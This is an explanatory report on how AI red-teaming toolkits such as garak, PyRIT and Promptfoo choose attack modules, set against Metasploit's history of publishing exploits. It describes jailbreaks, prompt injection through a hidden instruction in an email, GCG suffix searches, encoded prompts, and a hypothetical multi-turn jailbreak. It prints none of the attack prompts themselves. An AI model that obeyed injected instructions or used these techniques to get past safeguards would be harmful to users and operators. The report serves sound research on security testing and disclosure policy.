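# How open-source AI red-teaming toolkits decide which attacks to include

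## What is an attack module, and what do maintainers decide when they include one?

An AI red-teaming toolkit is software that runs known attacks against a language model, or an application built on one, and records which attacks succeed. Red teaming a language model consists mostly of writing inputs that lead it to behave in ways its developer or operator did not want. Toolkits store these attacks as reusable code. An attack module is one packaged attack that a user can run against many targets, which are the models or applications being tested. A project's maintainers, the people who can merge new code into it, choose which modules to include.

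Three open-source projects come up most often. One is garak, the Generative AI Red-teaming & Assessment Kit, which the chipmaker NVIDIA backs. On the project's home page, NVIDIA's *garak*, the developers say they aim to lift "the LLM security poverty line", meaning that teams without specialists should also be able to test their systems. By mid-November 2026, garak had about 10,000 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough gauge of interest) and 99 contributors on the code-hosting site GitHub, according to Trendshift's *NVIDIA/garak*.

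Microsoft's AI Red Team and outside contributors develop PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's heavy use of it on Microsoft's own products. The review site AppSec Santa counted 3,400 stars and 117 contributors around February 2026, and the figures are probably higher now.

Promptfoo, the largest of the three, began as a start-up's product. OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it was buying the company, and Promptfoo now describes itself as part of OpenAI, with its code still under the permissive MIT licence. Its founders, Webster and D'Angelo, reported more than 350,000 developers as users, 130,000 of them active each month, in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*. Trendshift's *promptfoo/promptfoo* showed 26,800 stars and 322 contributors in early November 2026.

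NVIDIA, Microsoft and OpenAI all release language models, so the attacks they pay people to publish may work on their own products as well as their competitors'.

### One scan, from prompt to report

Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) modelled garak on Nmap, a 1997 program that finds the machines and services on a network by sending packets and reading the replies. garak similarly sends prompts to a language model and reads its answers. A shop could test its customer-service chatbot this way.

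The shop's engineer first sets up a generator, garak's term for the connector that sends text to the target and returns its replies. The target can be almost any service that returns text. The attacks themselves are in the probes, garak's name for attack modules. Each probe tests for one kind of failure, such as leaking private data or writing malware, and may send thousands of prompts in a run. The project's current manual, NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, gives the total as more than 190 probes. These are grouped into families. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) counted 33 families, including one whose four probes put requests into different grammatical tenses. The engineer can also switch on a buff, which paraphrases, translates or encodes the prompts before they reach the target.

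Language models' answers to the same prompt vary, so garak sends each prompt five times by default. A detector then checks every answer. Some detectors look for words that signal a failure, while others are classifiers, small models trained to recognise toxic text or false claims. Detection is the least reliable step. Derczynski and colleagues call automatic detection of failures a "severely challenging open problem" and concede that a keyword detector catches one known issue but misses its variants.

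The scan produces a report with a failure rate for each probe, a complete log, and a separate "hit log" of the prompts that worked and the model's answers. In garak's *FAQ*, the maintainers answer "No" to the question of whether the results have scientific validity. A higher pass rate is better, but scores from different probes can't be meaningfully compared. Derczynski and colleagues also argue that not every hit matters, because if a model's operator has no policy against some kind of output, producing it "may be bad form, but it is not a security issue".

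Results also depend on what the target can do, so a module that is useless against one target can be the most revealing test of another. In a sample run in NVIDIA's manual, many more encoded prompts worked against ChatGPT than against an older GPT-3 model. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that a weaker model may be unable to decode the prompt, in which case the hidden instruction has no effect.

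A scanner mostly finds weaknesses to attacks that somebody has already added to it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company statement that NVIDIA treats garak as a "highest-priority assessment" of its own models before release. But it gave NVIDIA no credit for open-ended red teaming by outsiders, on the ground that a catalogue of known attack types does not replace experts looking for unknown ones. garak does have some adaptive probes, which write new prompts in response to the target's answers, but most users will still never test for an attack that the maintainers leave out.

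### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Most modules contain one of two kinds of attack. The first is the jailbreak, an input that makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. The user is the attacker and is trying to get past the developer's safeguard.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those from the application's builder or user. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of an assistant that summarises email. A scammer sends a message containing a hidden instruction, and the assistant's summary then shows the user a malicious link. The user is the victim and has typed nothing unusual. The attack works because language models often fail to distinguish instructions from the data they are processing.

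People use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. In 2024 Derczynski and colleagues listed the widely circulated "Do Anything Now" prompts under prompt injection, and garak's manual now lists the same family of prompts under jailbreaks. The difference matters to maintainers because it affects who can fix the flaw. Retraining the model is up to its developer, but the builder of an email assistant can also limit what the assistant may read or do.

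### Technique, payload and automation

An attack on a model has three separable parts. The technique is the method of getting past a safeguard. The payload is the harmful request or instruction that the technique carries. Automation sends the attack, evaluates the answer and, in many modules, tries again with a changed prompt.

PyRIT divides the work among separate components, which Microsoft compares to Lego bricks. Datasets hold the prompts, converters transform them, attacks combine the components, and scorers judge the outcome. Prompts from one attack will work in another. In Promptfoo, plugins supply the payloads and separate components called strategies deliver them. Promptfoo's *Red Team Plugins* lists 157 plugins and describes each as a trained model that produces malicious payloads, although eleven are ready-made collections of test cases from research datasets.

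Because the parts are separable, a project can accept one and refuse another. For example, it can ship a technique with a harmless payload, as security testers have long done. One of garak's probes checks whether a target will let through the EICAR signature, a harmless string that antivirus programs treat as malware by convention, so that people can test their defences without handling a real virus. Harmless payloads also work for much of prompt injection, where the tester only needs to show that the target obeyed a planted instruction to print some odd word. They work less well for jailbreaks, because a model may refuse a request for weapons instructions but grant a milder one. A mild payload can therefore leave the tester unsure whether the model would have refused the dangerous request.

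### What packaging adds to a paper

Most of these attacks start out in research papers or on social media. According to Derczynski and colleagues, red teams working on image systems already had a shared library of attacks, but those working on language models had to rely on code published with a paper or write their own from its text. They add that much of the existing code needed "significant modification to run in a general setting".

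Research code usually targets only the one or two models in the paper and measures success with a script for that paper's benchmark. Whoever turns it into a module replaces the fixed model with a connector to any target, attaches a detector and gives the module a name that users can type. In garak, contributors only have to write a probe, because the framework supplies the rest. Derczynski and colleagues compare this to Metasploit, a penetration-testing framework to which contributors add working exploits for newly found software flaws. The users they have in mind are "non-experts" who want to assess a model quickly.

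Packaging an attack as a module adds much more for some attacks than for others. GCG searches for a string of characters that weakens a model's refusals when appended to a request. The search takes a lot of computation and normally requires full access to the model's parameters. garak can run new searches, and it also includes strings from earlier ones, which a user can send to a commercial model whose parameters are secret. The module lets a user run with a command what would otherwise be a research project. A module adds less to a handwritten jailbreak, because anyone can copy the text from a forum, but the toolkit still provides volume, repetition and scoring. Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that handwritten jailbreaks circulate on forums far more widely than GCG strings do.

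Using these toolkits still takes some skill. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) contrasts garak, PyRIT and promptfoo, which an operator must configure, with a newer agent from the security company Dreadnode that takes a goal in ordinary language and assembles the attack itself. If such agents spread, even configuration will no longer be an obstacle.

### Five decisions about one module

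Lantern is a hypothetical attack module based on a jailbreak published by a university group. The jailbreak spreads a forbidden request over a long, innocent-looking conversation. The group's code runs on a single open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) and comes with fifty harmful test requests. A volunteer adapts the code to a toolkit and asks the maintainers to include it. Their inclusion policy, written or unwritten, has to cover five things.

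Maintainers must decide whether to accept Lantern at all. They could take the conversation method and drop the fifty requests, leaving users to supply their own. They could also turn it down because it duplicates an existing module or no longer works on any current model. *PyRIT* (2024) reports that Microsoft's developers had accepted every outside contribution up to then, so a project can grow large without refusing anything. A refusal has limited effect because open licences let projects borrow from each other. Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner* includes a family of tests named after garak, and *Augustus* (2026), a scanner from the security firm Praetorian with more than 210 attacks, has many probe names that match garak's.

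Maintainers also decide when to merge a module. Suppose Lantern works on three commercial models whose vendors have never heard of it. The maintainers can merge it the same day, or they can make sure the vendors hear about it first and wait for an agreed period, a practice known as coordinated disclosure. Since the paper is already public, waiting would delay only the release of a more convenient version of the attack.

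The form of the module affects how long it stays useful to attackers and defenders. Lantern could ship as a generic method, for which the user supplies both the forbidden request and a second model to conduct the conversation. It could ship as two hundred ready-made prompts, which take no skill to send but become less effective as vendors update their models. Or it could ship as a trained generator that writes new prompts. garak has included a small generator since 2024. Derczynski and colleagues trained GPT-2, already an old and weak model by then, on conversations in which people had provoked bad behaviour from a chatbot. It drew toxic text from all seven models they tried, at rates from 1.0% for GPT-3.5 to 26.7% for Meta's OPT 6.7B. The rates were low for the stronger models, but a generator can improve by training on prompts that worked, and garak's developers built theirs to retrain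 on the logs of earlier scans.

Whether Lantern runs by default affects who will use it. garak runs all its active probes unless the user says otherwise, and runs an inactive one only if the user asks for it by name. If Lantern is active, thousands of people who have never heard of it will test their systems against it. If it is inactive, its users will probably be people who already know what it does, including anyone who came looking for it. Maintainers may decide based on cost before they consider risk, because long conversations with a commercial model are expensive.

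Finally, the maintainers decide who may use Lantern. They can include all of it in the public download, publish the connecting code but keep the part that writes the attacks on their own servers, as Promptfoo does with many of its plugins, or reserve the module for customers they have vetted. If they publish everything, this is the hardest of the five decisions to reverse, because they can delete Lantern from the next release but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

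### The same command for everyone

Derczynski and colleagues write that people should use garak only with proper authorisation. Its licence doesn't require this, and the software cannot check whether users are authorised. An engineer at a bank and a fraudster who wants to misuse the bank's chatbot would run Lantern with the same command and get the same hit log. The log lists the prompts that worked, which the engineer could use to fix the chatbot and the fraudster could use to misuse it.

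garak's developers acknowledged this when they released it. They accepted that the tool "may initially allow malicious users to more successfully target LLMs", and expected a net gain in safety once people report the weaknesses they find. The two works they cite for that expectation concern the disclosure of flaws in conventional software, where a vendor can usually issue a patch. Whoever merges a module is betting that it will help people like the engineer more than people like the fraudster, who might have managed without it.

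## How did Metasploit decide which exploits to publish?

HD Moore made a similar bet in 2003, with exploits for conventional software. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in a program, often to gain control of the computer it runs on. Moore was then a penetration tester at a small consultancy, where he broke into clients' networks, with their permission, to find weak points. *Metasploit and Money* (hdm, 2010), which he wrote under his online handle, recounts that his team depended on a large stack of open-source and "somewhat-underground" tools, and that three attempts to organize its exploits had not solved the problem. Management told him there was no time for a development project, so he started one in his spare time.

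Over the next six months he found that typical public exploit code was useless for professional work. It used hard-coded memory addresses and left out the details a tester would need to adapt it to another system. Moore's framework gave every exploit a common design and kept it separate from the payload, which is the code that runs on the target once the exploit has got in, such as a program that gives the tester a command line.

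Version 1.0 came out in October 2003 with 11 exploits. Most people ignored it or told Moore to drop it. One critic, known as spoonm, sent a particularly nasty email about the code and then became the project's second developer. By late 2006 the project had more than 150 exploits, and Moore estimated that 90,000 people had downloaded the latest version that year, according to CRN's *Is The Metasploit Hacking Tool Too Good?*. The security company Rapid7 bought Metasploit in October 2009, kept the framework free and sold commercial versions built on it. BlackBerry's *AutoSploit Developer Improves Metasploit Penetration Testing* (2018) counts over 1,600 exploits.

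In the early years the maintainers judged contributions mainly on the quality of the code. The core developers completely rewrote most newcomers' first two or three modules before accepting them, but let the newcomers keep the credit. Moore told CRN that each developer decided when to release an exploit, and that the staff "doesn't enforce anyone's idea of 'responsible disclosure'".

### Why Moore published exploits

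Penetration testers need exploits that work. A scanner may report that a server runs a program with a known flaw, but the tester wants to show whether an attacker could get in. In *Security tool more harmful than helpful?* (Lemos, 2004), Moore said that such a demonstration also helps administrators persuade their employers to pay for patching. Companies could already buy tools of this kind, such as Core Security's Impact and Immunity's Canvas. Fyodor, who wrote Nmap, said that Metasploit "simply brought this capability to the masses".

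Administrators could also use exploits to check that a patch had worked. Moore told CRN that without exploits, administrators had to trust the installation blindly. In August 2012, according to the government-technology magazine GCN, attackers were exploiting a Java flaw that Oracle had not yet fixed, and Metasploit's developers wrote a module for it. After Oracle released a patch, the developers ran the module against it to confirm that the patch was effective.

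Companies that make intrusion-detection systems, which look for signs of attack in network traffic, need sample attacks to write reliable rules. Lemos reported that in 2004 Moore's project was putting recognisable signatures into its software to help them. But Moore also worked on avoiding detection. In 2006 he wrote an Internet Explorer exploit that 26 virus scanners missed, and he was preparing a tool called eVade-o-Matic that would disguise browser attacks by making the code look different each time. Such work can show vendors where their detection products fail, but it helps attackers until the vendors improve them.

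Moore also argued that criminals already had the exploits. In 2012 he told GCN that almost all the exploits in Metasploit had appeared in real attacks first. He told TechTarget's *Metasploit Review* that for flaws in browsers and similar programs, the developers usually started from a captured attack and produced a clean version. Rapid7's *Security Death Match*, a blog post promoting Metasploit over its paid rivals, describes the industry as "anywhere from a month to a year behind the bad guys". If that is right, a new module adds little to what criminals can do as a group, but it may still help individual gangs a lot, because a gang with a valuable exploit has good reason not to share it.

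His remaining argument was that publicity makes vendors patch. Rapid7's post claims that publication in Metasploit has sped up many security updates for flaws that vendors had known about for months, but gives no examples. CRN gives one from early 2006, when Moore published an exploit for an unpatched flaw in the way Windows handled a type of image file, and Microsoft released its fix five days ahead of schedule. Moore believed that publicity also made users patch, since many organisations "do not patch systems until a working exploit is released". When administrators complained that he could now break into their systems, he replied that they should patch them.

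Putting pressure on vendors requires publishing exploits, or at least a credible threat to do so, but testing, patch-checking and detection don't. A company could meet those other needs by selling exploits to customers it has vetted, as Core Security did. Rapid7 responded that many organisations can't afford the paid tools. It also objected on grounds of fairness, arguing in its post that sellers who choose their customers are deciding that a government may have an exploit and its opponents may not.

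### The critics' case

When Metasploit 2.0 came out in April 2004, critics called it a "script kiddie tool", using the slang for an attacker who can run a finished attack but could not build one. Peter Lindstrom, an analyst at Spire Security, told Lemos that about ten serious researchers would find Metasploit interesting, along with "about 10,000 kiddies" who would attack each other and leave companies' security staff "caught in the middle". Moore accepted that the tool would make flaws easier to exploit. Stephen Northcutt of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, thought it would change nothing because attackers were already writing exploits by hand. That is a fair point about skilled attackers, but Lindstrom was worried about unskilled ones.

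By 2012 Lindstrom was making the argument more carefully. He conceded to TechTarget that an organisation can reduce its own risk by testing with Metasploit, but he thought total risk rises because attackers can use a new exploit long before most organisations have time to patch.

Rich Mogull, a security analyst who used Metasploit himself, asked in *A Question* (2008) what good it does to release attack code straight after a patch if administrators can already tell for certain which systems are vulnerable. He wrote that loading a module usually takes far less time than patching a production system.

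A flaw in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, prompted the discussion. Its discoverer announced it in early July 2008 without details, the details leaked on 21 July, and the Metasploit module came out on 24 July. Five days later, about a third of DNS servers were still vulnerable. Andrew Jaquith, another analyst in the discussion, saw no increase in the rate of patching after the module appeared. This counts against Moore's claim that administrators wait for an exploit before patching, though five days is a short time to judge by. Jaquith also quoted a security manager at an investment bank who did not want public exploits but wanted "ways of assessing our vulnerability". He then blamed an earlier module for a surge in hostile scanning, but another commenter, Ivan, pointed out that an advisory and other exploit code had come out just before it.

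### The Internet Explorer dispute of 2006

Moore and Microsoft disagreed in June 2006 over how soon to publish an exploit for a flaw in a Windows service for dial-up connections. Microsoft released a patch on 13 June, and Moore published an exploit on 22 June. Microsoft wrote in its *Security Advisory* that it was "disappointed" with researchers who had published exploit code so soon after an update. Moore told eWeek that nine days was a significant delay in the security world and that "even dial-up users" could finish an automatic update in that time. He added that other firms sold exploits privately, often before the vendor knew about the flaw.

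In July Moore published a browser bug every day. He had found them with fuzzers, programs that feed altered data to software to see whether it breaks. The Register's *Daily flaws ratchet up debate* (2006) reports that he had already warned browser makers that attackers could use such tools, and that the response seemed slow. Moore said in CIO New Zealand's *After feud, researcher promises daily browser bugs* that he left out the details that would let an attacker run code on a victim's machine. A Russian attacker emailed him to complain that Moore had exposed a flaw the attacker was using, which supports Moore's view that criminals were ahead.

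According to *A Month of Browser Bugs* (Schneier, 2006), 25 of the 31 bugs were in Internet Explorer. Schneier guessed that Moore could easily have continued for another month. Schneier also saw some merit in Eric Rescorla's argument that looking for new flaws is a waste of time, because so many remain that fixing a few does not make the software more secure. If Rescorla was right, publicity could make a vendor patch a flaw without making its users noticeably safer.

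One of the 25 provides the critics' best evidence. On 18 July Moore published a bug, known as setSlice, that crashed the browser. On the night of 26 September he released a Metasploit module that used it to take control of a fully patched Windows XP machine, and Byrd (2006) told other testers about the module the next day in *Exploit module available for WebViewFolderIcon setSlice 0-day*. Microsoft's fix was not due until 10 October. The SANS Internet Storm Center wrote in *Yellow* that it saw the exploit spreading on 29 September and raised its public alert level. A day later Evron (2006) reported in *setSlice exploited in the wild* that attackers were using the exploit on a massive scale to install malware, including a phishing trojan.

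The attacks became widespread within four days of the module's release, while users had no patch to install. The timing makes it likely that Moore's release helped the attackers, though it does not prove that they copied his code. He had also found the bug himself, so he could not defend the module as a clean copy of an exploit criminals were already using.

Moore could answer that Microsoft had had ten weeks to fix the flaw since he published the harmless version. McMillan reported that the company had by then patched only two of the flaws Moore had found, and Moore said its engineers had not managed to investigate almost a third of them. Microsoft's public relations agency replied that most of the Internet Explorer bugs would only close the browser, and that fixes would probably wait for a service pack, a large periodic update. The crash bug evidently did not put enough pressure on Microsoft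 to fix setSlice quickly, and the working exploit added that pressure but put Internet Explorer's users at risk.

Some specialists changed their minds about publishing exploits. Marcus Ranum of Tenable Network Security told TechTarget in 2012 that he would once have said Metasploit "absolutely increases risk". By then he thought that it also pushed owners to strengthen their systems, and that nobody knew enough to tell which effect was greater. David Litchfield had published code that someone used as the basis for SQL Slammer, a worm that hit 75,000 systems in 2003 even though a patch was available. The episode convinced him that researchers must consider the consequences of what they publish. He still defended Metasploit, arguing that without it criminals would write their own tools and defenders would have none.

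### The acceptance guidelines

Metasploit's *Acceptance Guidelines* are its written policy on what to include. The maintainers describe the rules as "should"s rather than "must"s and allow exceptions, especially for new kinds of attack.

A module should have a clear goal. An exploit should give the user a shell (a command line on the target machine). A module used after a break-in should gain higher privileges or collect useful data. Modules that do anything else go into an "auxiliary" category, but they still need a well-defined task, such as gathering information for an exploit.

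An exploit should also be reliable. The maintainers want modules that work with little configuration and don't depend on exact timing or on conditions in memory that the user can't control. Unreliable exploits are a particular problem for penetration testers, who may crash a client's server. If an exploit is for special hardware or for software with no free version, the contributor should send a recording of the network traffic to show that it worked.

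Contributors should list only the targets on which they have tested the exploit. They should also add a check function where this is easy, which looks for signs of a vulnerability without exploiting it. The check may be enough for an administrator who only wants to know which machines need a patch.

The maintainers are more selective about denial-of-service modules, which make a system unavailable. Such a module should be asymmetric, so that the attacker uses far fewer resources than the target loses, and should have "some interesting feature". They rule out anything comparable to a SYN flood, which overwhelms a server with connection requests. They would accept the equivalent of Bailiwicked, the DNS module that Mogull and Jaquith were arguing about. Slowloris, which ties up a web server by holding many connections open, is borderline and needs some justification. A SYN flood can do a lot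 of damage, so the maintainers are evidently selecting for technical interest here rather than for safety.

Metasploit's maintainers find most attacks on web applications "generally uninteresting" unless the module reliably produces a shell or a useful information leak. The application must also be popular and widely deployed. For example, they would welcome an exploit that gives a shell on machines running a popular content management system, but would refuse one that makes private Facebook profiles public, because Facebook has "exactly one deployed instance".

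The maintainers don't explain their reasoning, but it is easy to reconstruct. Thousands of organisations run their own copies of a content management system, and each needs to find out whether its copy is vulnerable. Facebook's code runs on Facebook's servers, so its staff can learn about the flaw from a private report and protect every user with a single fix. Almost anyone else who ran the module would be attacking another person's account. A commercial language model also runs on servers its developer controls, although many other companies build applications on it.

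Other publishers of exploits have similar rules. The moderator of the Bugtraq mailing list sent back posts whose example exploits named real websites and asked the senders to remove the names (dm, 2010, *Administrivia*). The Exploit Database, a public archive, does not accept flaws "targeted against live websites". It also requires working code and refuses several kinds of minor flaw, including those that only an attacker with administrator access could use.

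Apart from the Facebook example, Metasploit's guidelines deal almost entirely with quality and usefulness. They don't require contributors to estimate how much harm a module could do if misused. Metasploit's separate contribution rules for developers do cover damage to the target. Some modules start in a "defanged" mode that blocks a risky action, such as permanently changing the main administrator's password, until the user turns the mode off. This mode can prevent accidental damage during a test, but an attacker can also turn it off.

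The same contribution rules let the maintainers take over a volunteer's incomplete module to release it faster if criminals are already exploiting the flaw it targets. This follows from Moore's argument that defenders are the ones catching up. Contributors must also state whether they used AI tools, because the maintainers have received several AI-written modules that "looked really neat, and did nothing" they were supposed to do.

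### Unpatched flaws and the disclosure window

Metasploit accepts modules for flaws that the vendor has not patched or does not know about. Under the acceptance guidelines, Rapid7 offers to handle disclosure for contributors by contacting the vendor and releasing the exploit after "a fixed 90-day window". Rapid7's own staff must follow this process for flaws they find, but outside contributors can decline it and still receive full credit.

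The 90-day figure does not match Rapid7's current *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure (CVD) Policy*. By default, the company publishes about 60 days after it first tries to reach the vendor. It may extend this to about 90 days if the vendor is making a good-faith effort to finish a fix. The guidelines are probably out of date, since they also call for HttpFingerprint, a code component that the contribution rules describe as deprecated. Both 60 and 90 days are within the normal range of 45 to 90 days given in *Choosing a Disclosure Policy* by CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws.

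Rapid7 (2022) explained that its earlier "one size fits all" approach had run into too many exceptions. The company now varies the wait by type of flaw:

| Type of flaw | When Rapid7 expects to publish details |
|---|---|
| Default | About 60 days after contacting the vendor, with a possible 30-day extension |
| Attackers already exploiting it | About 72 hours after discovery, with or without a fix |
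| Failed patch | Immediately, or up to 45 days after telling CERT/CC |
| No vendor, or no response from the vendor | 45 days after giving CERT/CC the details |
| Danger to health or safety, as in medical devices | 30 days after a fix is available, or after up to 180 days without one |
| Hosted service that only one company can fix | Case by case after a fix; under the default rule if the flaw is still open after 60 days |
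| Trivial, or limited to one ordinary website | Possibly never |

Unlike the acceptance guidelines, this policy takes harm into account. Rapid7 waits longest before publishing flaws that could injure people, and it may never publish one that affects only a single website. But its usual precaution is to delay publication, and it describes releasing public exploit code as "core to our mission".

### Keeping mass automation out of the core

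In September 2006 Moore introduced db_autopwn, a command for attacking many machines at once. After the user scanned a network, the command matched each machine with exploits that might work on it and launched them all. It could choose exploits by the flaws a scanner had found or, more crudely, by the kind of service the machine was running. Moore warned in Rapid7's *Metasploit 3.0 Automated Exploitation* (2006) that the cruder method could cause "a fair amount of collateral damage". He told users to load only machines they had permission to attack.

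The maintainers removed db_autopwn in late 2011. One of them, todb (2011), told a user on the project's mailing list that they were "actively discouraging" built-in automation. He quoted the acceptance guidelines, which say modules should not launch other modules and automation belongs in outside tools. His message justifies this on grounds of usability, without mentioning misuse: the automated components "rarely did what users expected", and configuring them had become a nightmare. Rapid7's *Six Ways to Automate Metasploit* (2011) also explains the removal without mentioning misuse, saying that db_autopwn had "started off as a joke" and crashed more often than it produced useful results.

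Rapid7 still helped people automate attacks in other ways. In its post, it recommended scripts, plugins and a remote interface, and pointed out that customers of the paid version, Metasploit Pro, were already running automated exploitation outside working hours. A volunteer maintained db_autopwn in a separate copy of the code. According to BlackBerry, in January 2018 a developer called VectorSEC released AutoSploit, a free script that collects targets automatically and runs Metasploit against them. The maintainers did not design the rule against automation in the core as a safeguard, though it looks like one, and it did not stop an outsider from adding automation.

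### Labels and harmless checks in other tools

Nmap's developers label risky scripts so that careful users don't run them by accident, though the labels also make aggressive scripts easier to find. Nmap's *Usage and Examples* lists categories for the scripts that extend the scanner, including "safe", "intrusive", "exploit" and "dos", for denial of service. Fyodor (2008) wrote that Nmap had no scripts intended to crash services, but that he wanted a "dos" category if it ever added one.

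The company ProjectDiscovery puts stricter limits on its open-source scanner Nuclei, whose checks, called templates, come from more than 10,000 contributors. According to ProjectDiscovery's *Open by design, trusted by enterprises*, a template must show that an attacker could exploit the flaw, because a version number alone is not enough evidence. But it may send only read-only requests that do no damage. Staff reproduce the flaw in a lab, and a second reviewer repeats the test before the template is accepted. The staff give priority to products that many customers use.

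During the Log4Shell emergency, caused by a flaw in a very widely used logging library, a volunteer submitted a template within hours. ProjectDiscovery's staff removed its destructive payloads, tested it on several server configurations and released it the same day. The template let users check whether they were vulnerable without giving them a finished break-in tool, although a skilled attacker could still have learned from it how to trigger the flaw.

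## What do the written rules of AI red-teaming toolkits say?

The maintainers of AI red-teaming toolkits have spread their inclusion policies across contribution guides, code references and the papers that introduced the tools, whereas Metasploit's maintainers put most of theirs in one document. Most of the AI toolkits' texts explain at length how to write an attack module but only briefly which modules the maintainers want. garak's maintainers are the most explicit about this.

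### What garak's maintainers accept

In garak's *Writing a Probe*, the maintainers welcome probes with "novel, demonstrated, substantial function". They judge novelty against the probes garak already has. A famous jailbreak is therefore novel if garak lacks it, and an unpublished attack may not count as novel if it closely resembles an existing probe.

To count as demonstrated, a probe needs a research article or experiments showing that it works and "unlocks something somewhere that wasn't unlocked without it". This is sensible because testers have little use for an attack that never succeeds. But the rule sets no upper limit on how effective an attack can be. Evidence that a jailbreak defeats every major model would make a very strong case for including it, and would interest an attacker just as much.

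Substance means having enough prompts, with good variation among them. garak reports one percentage per probe, however many prompts the probe sends, and a percentage based on a single prompt is nearly worthless. The maintainers suggest thirty prompts as a reasonable minimum. That is still a small sample. If a target fails half the time, thirty independent prompts give a standard error of about nine percentage points.

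Lantern, the hypothetical jailbreak that spreads a forbidden request over a long conversation, would probably meet garak's written rules. It has a paper and fifty test requests, so the only possible objection is its resemblance to garak's existing probes.

The maintainers also say they are selective because every probe takes them time to review and maintain, and takes users time and money to run. They conclude that "care needs to be applied when selecting new probes". They don't mention that a probe might help an attacker.

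A probe must also fit garak's scope. In their contribution guide, garak's maintainers describe the project as a security toolkit "rather than a content safety or bias toolkit". By contrast, Confident AI's *The LLM Red Teaming Framework*, which introduces the toolkit DeepTeam, lists bias first among the vulnerabilities DeepTeam looks for. Not all of garak's own probes fit its stated scope. Those that Derczynski and colleagues listed in 2024 include one designed to get a model to complete ethnic slurs and another designed to provoke toxic text.

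The maintainers of garak also prefer finding weaknesses to benchmarking. A benchmark has to stay fixed so that people can compare scores over time, but the maintainers are happy to keep changing their tests. They therefore have a reason to keep adding attacks and no reason to preserve old ones that no longer reveal weaknesses.

### Proposing a probe to garak

In the FAQ, garak's maintainers tell people who want a probe but can't write one to open an issue on the project's GitHub page, with a description of the vulnerability and example prompts. Issues are public, so the request publishes the attack even if nobody turns it into a probe. If the vendor doesn't know about the flaw, the person making the request would have to send a private warning first.

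Contributors who write a probe themselves submit it in a pull request, a proposal to merge new code. garak's maintainers want the request to explain why the change is a good idea, what it adds, how it works, and where any borrowed code or data came from. Contributors must sign off each commit message, which in many open-source projects certifies that they have the right to submit the code. They must also write tests for new components, and the maintainers merge nothing until the whole test suite passes. One test fails if a probe has no written description.

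garak's maintainers ask for a reference for each probe as well. They prefer an academic paper, then a blog post, then a social media post. So they expect most attacks to have appeared somewhere already, but a post on social media is enough. Metasploit's developers have a similar habit: in their advice to newcomers, Metasploit's maintainers recommend starting with an exploit from the public Exploit Database.

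Each family of probes has its own inclusion criteria, which its author writes in one to three sentences at the top of the file. The guide's example is a family that tries to make a model print ANSI escape codes, which are sequences of characters that a terminal treats as commands. Every probe in that family must try to elicit such codes, or at least evidence that the target can produce them. The criteria cover codes with any effect, from moving the cursor to crashing the machine or installing software.

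garak's maintainers want contributors to name a probe after its technique, not its goal. A probe that swaps characters to obtain violent text should be named for the swapping, and the check for violence belongs in the detector. garak now also has a type of probe that contains only a technique. When a scan starts, garak supplies the harmful requests from a separate collection, and one technique can be combined with many of them.

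With this design, the maintainers could accept Lantern's conversational method without its fifty requests. A contributor can also list requests that a technique should never be used with, "even when in scope". This list is empty by default, and the guide has no advice on what to put in it. It could hold a safety rule, such as one against using an unusually effective jailbreak with requests about weapons, but the maintainers may have added it for technical reasons, since some techniques make no sense with some requests.

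The rule that bears most directly on dangerous attacks is in a November 2024 copy of garak's contribution file. The maintainers ask contributors to be "mindful of the risk of harm involved in publishing exploits" and accept only "responsibly disclosed vulnerabilities" (responsible disclosure is an older name for coordinated disclosure). They refer contributors to guidance from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes advice on software security. The contribution guide in the current manual contains neither the warning nor the rule, so it is unclear whether the rule still applies.

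Even if a disclosure rule applies, it only governs when an attack can be submitted. A contributor who has told the vendor and waited may submit an attack of any severity. The rule is also hard to apply to a jailbreak that has circulated on forums for months, has no known discoverer, and affects a dozen vendors.

### Tiers and default settings

garak's maintainers rank their probes in four tiers, numbered 1, 2, 3 and 9. The ranking looks at first like a scale of danger, but garak's maintainers created it for users who can't run everything and want to know where to start.

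The rules give a probe a higher tier if it reveals a security risk, meaning a threat to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the tested system and its data. They also favour probes for weaknesses that matter in common configurations. One example they give is a model that can write an attack on a templating language, which is software that fills in web pages. That result is useful if the language is popular, but nearly useless if the language only ever ran on a VAX, a type of computer from the 1970s. The rules also favour probes that test whether hostile prompts can undo a model's alignment training.

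| Tier | What a low score means for the tester |
|---|---|
| 1 | Possibly a problem; alert the security or alignment team |
| 2 | Possibly a problem if the target does worse than comparable models |
| 3 | Depends on how the tester uses the system |
| 9 | Usually safe to ignore; the probe is a duplicate, outdated, unstable or not adversarial |

Pass rates below 40% and z-scores below −0.125 count as low. The z-score measures how far the target is from the average of other models.

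This ranking differs greatly from a ranking of public danger. The maintainers call the malware-writing probes a good example of tier 2, because malicious code can be a problem if the tester's system generates and runs it, but "isn't really a dealbreaker". Someone worried about criminals using the model to write malware would see it differently, since criminals can run the code on their own machines. The maintainers also exclude content safety, which they describe as "making models say rude things", from their definition of security. That phrase doesn't obviously cover instructions for making a weapon.

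NVIDIA's *Create an Auditor Configuration* describes tiers as a measure of a probe's importance. NVIDIA's *Probe Reference*, an older table of garak's probes, puts the probe with the harmless EICAR antivirus test string in tier 9 and leaves it out of default scans. The same table puts the trained generator that tries to provoke toxic text in tier 2 and includes it in default scans.

garak's documentation is inconsistent about whether a new probe runs by default. *Writing a Probe* lists the starting value as active. The code reference, where garak's documentation software takes values directly from the program, lists it as inactive and in tier 9. The code reference is more likely to be right. If so, a new probe stays out of ordinary scans until somebody decides to switch it on.

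### PyRIT's rules on research and data

Microsoft's developers describe PyRIT as "a fantastic place" to do new research and to add existing research. They don't require a paper, and most of their advice is about fitting an attack into the framework. They want contributors to use PyRIT's terms even when the original paper uses different ones, so a component the researchers called a judge becomes a scorer. They also recommend opening an issue before starting so the team can advise on the approach.

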